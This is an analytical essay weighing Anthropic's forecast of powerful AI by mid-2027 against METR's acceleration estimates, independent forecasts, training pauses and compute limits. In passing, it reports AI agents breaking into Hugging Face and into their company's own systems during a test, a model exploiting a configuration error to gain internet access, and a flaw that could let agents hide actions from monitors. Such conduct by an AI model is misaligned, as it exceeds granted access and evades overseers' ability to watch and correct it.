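A system card is the technical and safety report that a company publishes with a model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models. When so few models determine the slope, one strong addition can change the estimate noticeably, so the rise from 1.7x to 1.9x doesn't mean that research accelerated by that much in four weeks.

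The private August figure also shows that Anthropic suspected a doubling earlier than the published numbers suggest. METR calculated from one indicator in the private report that the acceleration was already 1.97x, and Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold.

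The last two rows of the table describe different things, so they don't contradict each other. The system card concerns one existing model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the prospectus, where Anthropic says it reached its determination "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The determination is therefore partly a forecast, although Anthropic made it in a document for which it is legally liable. What Anthropic determined is also a long way from full automation. McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

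### Is the engineering speed-up on schedule?

In the milestone timeline, AI speeds up engineers about fivefold in September 2026. METR didn't publish an engineering speed-up, but Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate. With the values he considered generous, a fivefold engineering speed-up makes AI progress about 1.6 times faster. The table below works backwards from METR's figures, assuming that about 60% of progress comes from research, as his numbers imply.

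| Total acceleration | Share due to AI | AI progress speed-up | Implied engineering speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 80% | 1.2x | About 2x |
| 2x | 50% | 1.5x | About 4x |
| 2x | 80% | 1.8x | 7 to 8x |
| 3x | 80% | 2.6x | More than 20x |

On METR's central estimate, Anthropic was at or ahead of the September milestone, which is significant support for the company's view. In the spring, the speed-up seemed to be behind the timeline, even though capabilities seemed to be ahead of it. Greenblatt's scepticism depended heavily on the speed-up staying modest, and if METR is right, he badly underestimated it.

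A seven- or eightfold speed-up is hard to reconcile, though, with an autumn survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Researchers may find it hard to imagine losing colleagues with special skills, so the true figure could be higher. But with a sevenfold speed-up, a team could lose six out of seven people and get as much done, and the median researcher offered far less than that.

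OpenAI's models are similar in ability to Anthropic's, so AI is unlikely to be helping one company's engineers four times as much as the other's. Either Anthropic's acceleration has other large causes, or the formulas overstate how much faster engineers must work to produce it. An engineering speed-up of 2x to 4x at Anthropic seems more likely than 7x, and would put the company between the timeline's levels for March and August.

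The "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced in September sounds close to the junior research engineer due by then in the timeline. But without help, OpenAI's agents still fail at most tasks that would take half a day or more, and the company says people are central to its research.

### Will the acceleration continue to grow?

The next milestones are much more demanding. AI has to take over all research engineering by December 2026 and all AI research by February 2027, or by about late May if powerful AI arrives at the end of June. METR found in October that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

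Anthropic announced in September that, by its own index, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to classify it. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. That would be about seven months too late for even the latest schedule that fits the forecast.

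Todd's dates depend on the shape of the curve. An S-shaped curve fitted only to the February and August figures would reach 90% in late January 2027, almost exactly when the milestone timeline expects. But that curve also implies that Claude would be leading roughly half of Anthropic's research by October, which doesn't fit well with what METR heard from staff that month. Leading a piece of work under supervision is also easier than running a whole research programme without people.

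Powerful AI is most likely to arrive by Anthropic's date through a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up research and that research produces better AI sooner. Cotra warns that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. METR saw no important shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding. METR isn't confident in the conclusion, and its view of these limits changed several times as it learned more.

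Such a loop sustains itself only if each advance in AI raises researchers' output by more than it raises the difficulty of the next advance. If an advance raises output by 40% but makes the next equal advance 20% harder, progress speeds up by about 17% and the loop continues. If the next advance is 50% harder, progress slows by about 7% despite the better AI. Because easy ideas run out, as Cotra points out, and Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before, AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain a doubled pace.

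A simple calculation shows how strong the loop would have to be. An "ordinary year" here means the progress Anthropic made in a year at its old pace. Over the past year, the company made two ordinary years of progress and its pace roughly doubled. The table shows how much progress it would make between the end of October 2026 and the end of June 2027 if every further two ordinary years of progress doubled its pace again.

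| Pace in October 2026 | If the pace stays constant | If the pace keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 0.9 ordinary years | 1.0 ordinary years |
| 2x | 1.3 ordinary years | 1.8 ordinary years |
| 3x | 2.0 ordinary years | 3.4 ordinary years |

Naam used a relationship between index scores and task length in which one ordinary year of progress corresponds to about three doublings of task length. Todd estimated that the best models in November had a time horizon of about 35 hours. At a constant twice the ordinary pace, this would grow to about 560 hours by the end of June 2027, or about seven weeks of an engineer's work after halving METR's figure for tasks inside a company. AI would then have passed the June 2026 milestone but not the September one. If the pace kept increasing, AI would reach the September milestone of about 1,000 hours around mid-June 2027. The timeline puts powerful AI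 six months after that milestone, so even with a working feedback loop, it would probably arrive several months late.

But if the pace was already 3x in October, the top of METR's range, and keeps growing, AI would reach a task length of 1,000 hours in late March. Progress would then be at least five times as fast as it used to be for the three months to the end of June, making powerful AI by that date a real possibility. It could also come sooner if Anthropic has an unreleased model well ahead of the public ones, since each extra doubling of task length saves about two months at a 2x pace.

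Two other assumptions in the calculation also favor the forecast. The first is that the doubling of Anthropic's pace came from a loop that will repeat, which contradicts nostalgebraist's explanation. The second is that scores on checkable tasks translate into success at engineering, although agents do much worse on real work. For AI's help with its own development to bring powerful AI by early 2027, the pace in October must have been near the top of METR's range, the loop must strengthen faster than good ideas and spare computing power run out, and AI's judgement must improve along with its scores.

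## What do independent forecasters expect?

None of the main independent forecasts clearly gives powerful AI a better than even chance of arriving by the end of June 2027, though several people who follow AI research closely think it could arrive within a year or so. The published dates run from 2027 to 2050, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. Most forecasters give only a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened, which doesn't show how likely they think it is by mid-2027.

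The public website Metaculus combines the predictions of almost 2,000 people. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, moved its forecast dates sharply forward on 10 November 2026 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Jason Lee, 2026) compares the institute's definition of AGI with those of other groups. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024. Rodriguez reports the latest views of Greenblatt and of Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher.

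| Forecaster and date | What has to arrive | Central date or probability | Chance by end of June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, about October 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | 3 September 2027 | About 45% |
| Metaculus, about October 2026 | "General" AI | 8 November 2030 | Under 25% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | Not stated |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Probably under 20–36% |
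| Shlegeris, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year | Under one in three |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | AGI | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | Presumably very low |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Human-level AI | Reportedly 2042 | Presumably low |
| Greenblatt, November 2025 | Powerful AI | Probably within ten years | 6% |
| OpenAI's target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not a forecast |

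Two of the figures in the last column are rough calculations. Metaculus users put a 25% chance on weakly general AI by 23 September 2026 and 50% by 3 September 2027. Spreading the difference evenly between those dates gives 45% by the end of June 2027. The same method turns Lifland and colleagues' 35–65% before 2028 into 20–36% by the end of June 2027. This is probably too high, because they expect AI to take over AI research first and other work afterwards, so more of their probability should fall late in 2027.

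Their forecast of AI that can do all white-collar work most closely matches Anthropic's. They mean systems better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as demanding as powerful AI. Shlegeris forecasts superintelligence, which is more demanding still. Powerful AI would presumably come first, so his forecast implies at least a one in three chance of powerful AI by November 2027.

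### What the Metaculus questions require

The highest probability in the table is for a system that could fall far short of powerful AI. As Metaculus has long worded the question, "weakly general AI" means a single system that can do all of the following:

- reliably pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on Winogrande, a test of common sense, or on something comparable;
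- do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

A good school pupil could do these things. Models that help to prove the Riemann hypothesis are far beyond SAT mathematics, so the question probably remains open because of its special conditions. For example, a model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams. In late October 2026, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that a system would qualify by a date that had already passed. Some may expect an existing system to qualify once somebody tests it properly, and others may not have updated their predictions. If no existing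 system qualifies, the same figures imply only about a 25% chance by the end of June 2027.

The "general AI" question has stricter criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges deliberately ask difficult questions. It must average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. It must also be able to use a suitable robot to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

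None of this requires original research or weeks of independent work, so a system could qualify while being far less capable than a Nobel Prize winner. But the robot requirement makes the question stricter than Greenblatt's three tests, which cover only remote work. The 2030 median may therefore reflect forecasters' doubts about robots as much as about intelligence.

On another Metaculus question, forecasters estimate how long superintelligence will take after weakly general AI. Their median fell from 42 months in February 2025 to 28 in the newest figures. Adding 28 months to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030. That is ten months before the median for "general AI", which should arrive before superintelligence, so the medians are inconsistent even though each makes sense alone. Part of the inconsistency arises because different people answered the two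 questions, and the robot requirement for "general AI" may explain some of the rest.

Metaculus users have also moved their forecasts later and then earlier. In February 2025, the median forecast for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* was 21 October 2027, and the median for general AI was July 2032. By June 2026, the medians were June 2028 and February 2033. About four months later, they were September 2027 and November 2030. The date for general AI moved more than two years earlier in that last period, which included GPT-6 Astra and the Navier–Stokes proof but ended before METR reported on Anthropic.

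### Why the dates lie decades apart

Different definitions explain the three-year gap between the two Metaculus questions but not the gap between 2027 and 2050. According to Lee, the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as AI that surpasses the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Lifland and colleagues set a higher bar, AI that beats the best experts at almost everything, yet give it a 35–65% chance before 2028. The groups must therefore disagree about how fast AI will improve.

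The forecasts come with conditions that make their dates look earlier than they are. The institute reported in June 2026 that its panel gave a median 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Its 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, so the panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, half of 80%. The AI Futures Project assumes that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so any deliberate slowdown would push its dates back.

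Some forecasts are old. The AI Impacts survey took place two months before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the surveyed researchers' median date for AI solving a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, and that AI did so in 2026. The survey's 2042 date for human-level AI is therefore poor evidence of what the same researchers would say now.

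The largest disagreement is about how much AI will speed up its own development. Lifland and colleagues focus on the superhuman AI researcher from *AI 2027*, which nearly matches Greenblatt's first test for powerful AI. They estimated its date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement, without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
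| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Only the last method puts the first test within Anthropic's period, and it deserves the least trust. Before METR's report, the speed-up that METR's figures imply had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of the group's model. Keeping only the matching simulations therefore relies on a small, extreme part of a model whose results had just been far off. When the group also required a plausible speed-up for May 2026, the dates moved later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion, and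 they published quickly because they considered the matter urgent.

The other methods put the first test between July 2027 and mid-2028. Automated AI research might bring the remaining abilities soon afterwards, but it would have to start several months sooner to fit Anthropic's date. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is later than most of these estimates. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company might "totally fail" to reach that goal, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). The Indian Express reported that by November 2026 OpenAI was claiming "strong progress" towards it.

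A sceptic can accept the arithmetic and still doubt that the trends lead to a system that can replace researchers. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh (2025) pointed out that companies were paying for exercises to train AI on tools like web browsers and Excel, which people learn to use on the job. He found it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to give AI that ability. His opponents reply that AI research may not need such learning, and some new evidence supports them. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results in which Opus 5 matched expert humans at judging which research ideas were promising. But those tasks had checkable answers, so the results don't settle whether AI can judge open-ended research.

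### How reality compares with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* can be checked more directly against events because it makes dated predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, and Kokotajlo's median at publication was already 2028.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, thirteen months of the scenario's progress would take twenty months. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead gave a range of 70 to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

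The scenario reaches something like powerful AI in September 2027, so AI would miss Anthropic's date even if it progressed at the scenario's full pace. At a steady 90% of that pace from the scenario's publication in April 2025, AI would reach that point in December 2027. At 75% it would get there in about June 2028, and at 65% around the end of 2028. To get there by the end of June 2027, AI would have had to progress at about 1.35 to 1.7 times the scenario's speed from August 2026 onwards.

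These percentages depend heavily on what the group counts. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower. The scenario expected a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. A critic in Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, while AI's help with research was at only 17% of the predicted pace. One reply pointed out that company revenue, a closer measure of real usefulness, had since overtaken the scenario.

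METR's report changed the estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure that had been furthest behind *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, which is five months ahead of the scenario. If the whole scenario ran five months early, powerful AI would arrive in April 2027, and Anthropic would be right. But a lead in research speed doesn't mean that AI already has the abilities the scenario describes. The jump from far behind schedule to well ahead in about nine months is also suspicious. AI's contribution may have grown that fast, or at least one of the two estimates may be badly wrong.

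### Who moved later and who moved earlier

Many forecasters pushed their predictions later during 2025. The *AI 2027* team put autonomous coding in the early 2030s, and Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than the scenario. According to HotNews.ro, Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, said many people had lengthened their timelines as they realised how uneven AI's performance was.

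Greenblatt also lowered his probability of fully automated AI research before 2028 in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), partly because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress he had thought quite plausible. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Dwarkesh quotes, moved his forecast slightly later because he thought that if companies needed billions of dollars' worth of expert examples to improve their models, the models still lacked a basic ability to learn.

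In 2026, the forecasts moved earlier instead. In the spring, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Their August forecasts changed little. The simplest version of their August reasoning tracked the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, minus one. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, so this quantity was 1. He thought it doubled every five months and would have to reach 19 for AI to replace programmers entirely. That would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

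METR's report then caused the largest revisions of the year. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than anyone else in the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. By 10 November, the whole group thought one would probably arrive in 2027. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong and that the report had moved him a lot towards expecting superintelligence within one to two years. Greenblatt apparently hasn't given a new probability for powerful AI by early 2027, but his old estimate of 6% no longer represents his view.

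Other forecasters changed their views less. Zvi made only minor changes because he had already expected AI to speed up research this much, and he argued that anyone who made a major update had been mistaken before. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually gives a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he estimates from the public scores that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before. Shlegeris replied that METR relied mainly on the evidence that Anthropic removed. Naam rejects the AI Futures Project's forecasts because he finds slower growth in real work.

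The agreement among forecasters who moved their dates earlier is weaker evidence than it looks, because they relied partly on the same report. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on their new forecast, and Greenblatt also revised his view in response to it. If Anthropic was mainly catching up with OpenAI, they all made the same mistake. They are experienced judges of this kind of evidence, but they can't see the removed material either.

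The Riemann proof came ten days after the AI Futures Project's update. In *AI #196*, Zvi records astonished reactions, including computer scientist Scott Aaronson's, but no forecaster seems to have published a new date for powerful AI because of the proof.

### How well earlier forecasts did

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd compared predictions from the previous 18 months with what happened, and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Most forecasters expected models to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours, as measured by METR, by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April. Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but the best model had 94% by September. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematical problem by the end of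 2027.

Greenblatt made a similar error about software. He had expected AI to handle tasks about four times as long as METR's figures indicated if the results were cheap and easy to check. In Redwood Research's April analysis, he estimated that the factor was about 20.

Cotra's forecasts in Planned Obsolescence (2026) cover a wider range of abilities. In January, she predicted what AI would do by the end of the year in mathematics, logistics, video, and playing and designing games. By August, AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was far ahead, but logistics and video were roughly on schedule. AI had clearly not met her harder logistics test, organising a wedding for 100 guests. She warned that tasks that are easy to specify are easier for AI, so she didn't think the fast results should automatically raise her estimates for more extreme milestones.

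Some forecasts have been too optimistic. The Decoder reported a Metaculus median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, but the question was still unresolved after that date. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the best model reached 81%. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, an annual review from the investment firm Air Street Capital, predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026. Lee points out that Benaich didn't define AGI, which makes the prediction very hard to score. Of his ten predictions from the year before, he judged two correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

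Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, which is a reason to give Anthropic's date a higher probability than the few percent that the older surveys imply. But Todd found that company leaders usually overestimated it slightly, and that what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to eighteen months. If the same proportions held for the two years from March 2025 to March 2027, powerful AI would arrive between March 2027 and March 2031. Anthropic's date is the earliest in that range, and nobody has tested the rule on forecasts this long.

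## Could pauses or a shortage of computing power break the date?

The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that companies develop AI as fast as they can, but OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026. The known interruptions set each company back by weeks, while AI is many months behind the milestone timeline, so these interruptions would not be the main reason for a missed date. A chip shortage probably wouldn't be the main reason either, though it could keep the number of copies below the millions in Amodei's definition of powerful AI.

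If no company has reached the capability when the forecast is judged in July 2027, the forecast is false. If a company has built powerful AI but kept it private, the forecast is true, because Anthropic predicted that such systems would "be built". If a company has built it but has only enough chips to run a few thousand copies, the forecast is true in the version Anthropic gave the government, which doesn't mention copies, but false under Amodei's full definition, which requires more of them.

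### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, and for how long

OpenAI began interrupting training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. On 20 July it shut down a service it used for training because agents had also compromised its own research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

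Separately, OpenAI said on 7 August that it would slow development of Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, until it had the right safeguards, because the model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

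In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI said training and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI now blocks internet access during this training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

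| Interruption | Dates | What stopped | Longest plausible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | Two weeks in July and August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | Until 28 August | That run | 5½ weeks |
| OpenAI's autumn pause | About 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
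| GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Public release | None for building the model |
| Anthropic's summer restrictions | Several weeks, reported 31 August | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | A few weeks |
| Anthropic's next model | November to January or later | The first stage of training | 6 weeks or more |

The delays in the table overlap, so they can't be added up. If OpenAI's largest run would otherwise have been going since 20 July, the two pauses together delayed it by about seven weeks. OpenAI's research as a whole lost less time, because smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued in August, as Fortune (2026) reported.

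Security work and monitoring can slow an AI company even without a pause. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that a push to secure the company's systems had put a quarter of production engineering projects on hold, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as running them. If it monitored everything it ran, the same chips would do about a sixth less work, and unlike a pause, this reduction would continue.

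OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later. OpenAI had already built the model it withheld, so the decision doesn't count against a forecast about what companies build.

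Anthropic was slower to hold anything back. In mid-August it said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It reported its own restrictions two weeks later, but they did not obviously slow it down, since it finished training two new models between August and October.

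On 30 November Anthropic announced a longer delay, moving the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with safety progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

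### How far a delay moves the date

Delaying one training run by six weeks delays AI progress by less than that, because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime and the later run benefits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled Anthropic's delay and estimated that it would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

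The forecast could be more sensitive than that if it depends on this model. If pretraining starts in mid-January, Anthropic has about five and a half months for pretraining, reinforcement learning and testing before the end of June. If these stages take five months, the model would be ready just in time, but a second six-week delay would make it late.

A waiting period between finishing a model and using it for AI research would slow progress more, because each generation would start helping to build the next one later. Anthropic has agreed to try a wait of 14 days, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90. Lifland estimates the median effects, all very uncertain, on two milestones:

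| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates assume companies keep to the waiting period throughout the acceleration. For the longer period, Lifland also assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

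Even a four-week delay would matter, because if powerful AI arrives by the end of June, it will most likely arrive close to that date. If the chance of arrival each day rises steadily from zero at the start of December to a peak at the end of June, a four-week delay would remove about a quarter of the total chance, turning 8% into 6%. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would remove three-quarters or more. But the 60-to-90-day wait is only a proposal, and Congress would have to act within weeks for it to have that effect. Amodei himself wrote that passing laws can take time, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

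### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Amodei first asked for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given it, which would be far more dangerous with more capable agents.

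He proposed that every leading company admit independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments try to coordinate worldwide. He wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. He argued that extra time had only recently become useful, because models were now capable enough for researchers to study deception and other dangerous behaviour directly.

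In the essay, Amodei argues that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't say whether "critical" means powerful AI. If it does, and he still expected powerful AI in early 2027, the slowdown he wanted would delay it to between early 2028 and early 2029. He may therefore still have expected powerful AI by the old date if there were no slowdown, but he no longer wanted it that soon.

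His other statements allow for a wide range of dates. In a February interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is small for a trend he has followed for more than a decade, but it is several times longer than the period in Anthropic's forecast. In January, in a passage Glenn Lockwood quotes, he had written that AI might be only one to two years from building the next generation by itself. On 30 November he wrote that AI could not yet do this but might be able to in the near future.

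No year-long slowdown has begun. According to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, but President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

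More short delays seem likely, however. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The company said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Sam Altman expects people's ability to monitor and align models to limit progress in the near term. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaw, but the two groups had not verified this.

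### Would a deliberate delay excuse a missed forecast?

Anthropic made its forecast to tell the government how fast the technology was moving. If companies are able to build powerful AI by the spring of 2027 but choose to wait, Anthropic will have been right about the technology, and its warnings may have helped cause the delay. Clark's version of the forecast, that the system would be "buildable", will be literally true.

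On the other hand, Anthropic's prediction was unconditional. Companies' decisions affect when powerful AI arrives, so a forecaster has to allow for them. Anthropic was especially well placed to do so, because it had already committed to pausing training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Any company can also claim afterwards that it held back, so accepting that excuse too easily would make such forecasts impossible to refute.

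If powerful AI arrives late, the length of the delay is a reasonable way to judge whether the pauses could explain it. Allowing seven weeks, the time OpenAI's largest run may have lost, is generous, since Anthropic's six-week delay may have set it back by only days. With that allowance, the pauses could explain an arrival by about 20 August 2027. The forecast would still be wrong as worded, but the missed date would be poor evidence that Anthropic had misjudged the technology. The pauses known so far could not explain a delay into 2028. A longer slowdown in 2027 would make the judgement harder, and the best evidence would then come from evaluators inside the companies who had seen how close the systems were to powerful AI.

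### Could a company run millions of fast copies?

Anthropic has reported that about 30,000 agents run at once on its main internal platform. Two million copies would be 67 times as many. But Anthropic's chips can run more than 30,000 agents, because that figure covers only staff use on one platform and the chips also serve customers. If those 30,000 agents all worked around the clock at 10 times human speed, they would already put in as many hours as 1.3 million full-time employees, though they don't have the ability of a Nobel Prize winner.

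Amodei's claim is that the chips used to train powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, and a rough calculation can test this without knowing the model's size. By a standard approximation, training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while running the model takes about two. The same chips can therefore process tokens about three times as fast when they run the model:

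tokens per second = 3 × e × (training tokens ÷ training time in seconds)

Here, e is the chips' efficiency when running the model divided by their efficiency when training it. Companies rarely publish training figures for their best models, so this estimate uses assumed values of 50 trillion training tokens and 100 days of training. If e is 1, the chips can process about 17 million tokens per second, while a person typing 40 words a minute produces about 0.9 tokens per second.

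| Speed of each copy | Copies if e = 1 | Copies if e = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times human typing | 2 million | 650,000 |
| 100 times human typing | 200,000 | 65,000 |

On these assumptions, a company could just about run two million copies at the slowest speed Amodei gives, but running millions at 100 times human speed would take at least ten times as many chips. If monitoring uses as much computing power as OpenAI estimates, every figure would fall by about a sixth. The figures would rise if the company also used chips beyond those it trained the model on. Typing speed is only a rough basis for comparison, because agents write out reasoning that people do in their heads and read far more than they write.

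In its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI generated about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, or 410,000 per second. If 10,000 agents shared the work throughout, each wrote about 41 tokens per second, roughly 46 times as fast as the typist. AI has therefore already reached the required speed with thousands of copies. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the work. If the total was $3 million, each agent cost about $3.40 an hour, and a million agents would cost about $30 billion a year at that rate. An hourly cost of $3.40 is cheap for the work of a Nobel Prize winner, so finding enough chips would be a bigger obstacle than the price of each copy.

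Greenblatt's third test needs far fewer copies, only enough to take over about a quarter of America's remote white-collar work. If 60 million Americans have such jobs, a quarter is 15 million. A copy that works around the clock at 10 times human speed puts in the hours of 42 full-time employees, so about 360,000 copies would be enough. That is 12 times Anthropic's 30,000, but well below the 650,000 in the table, even with the chips running at a third of their training efficiency.
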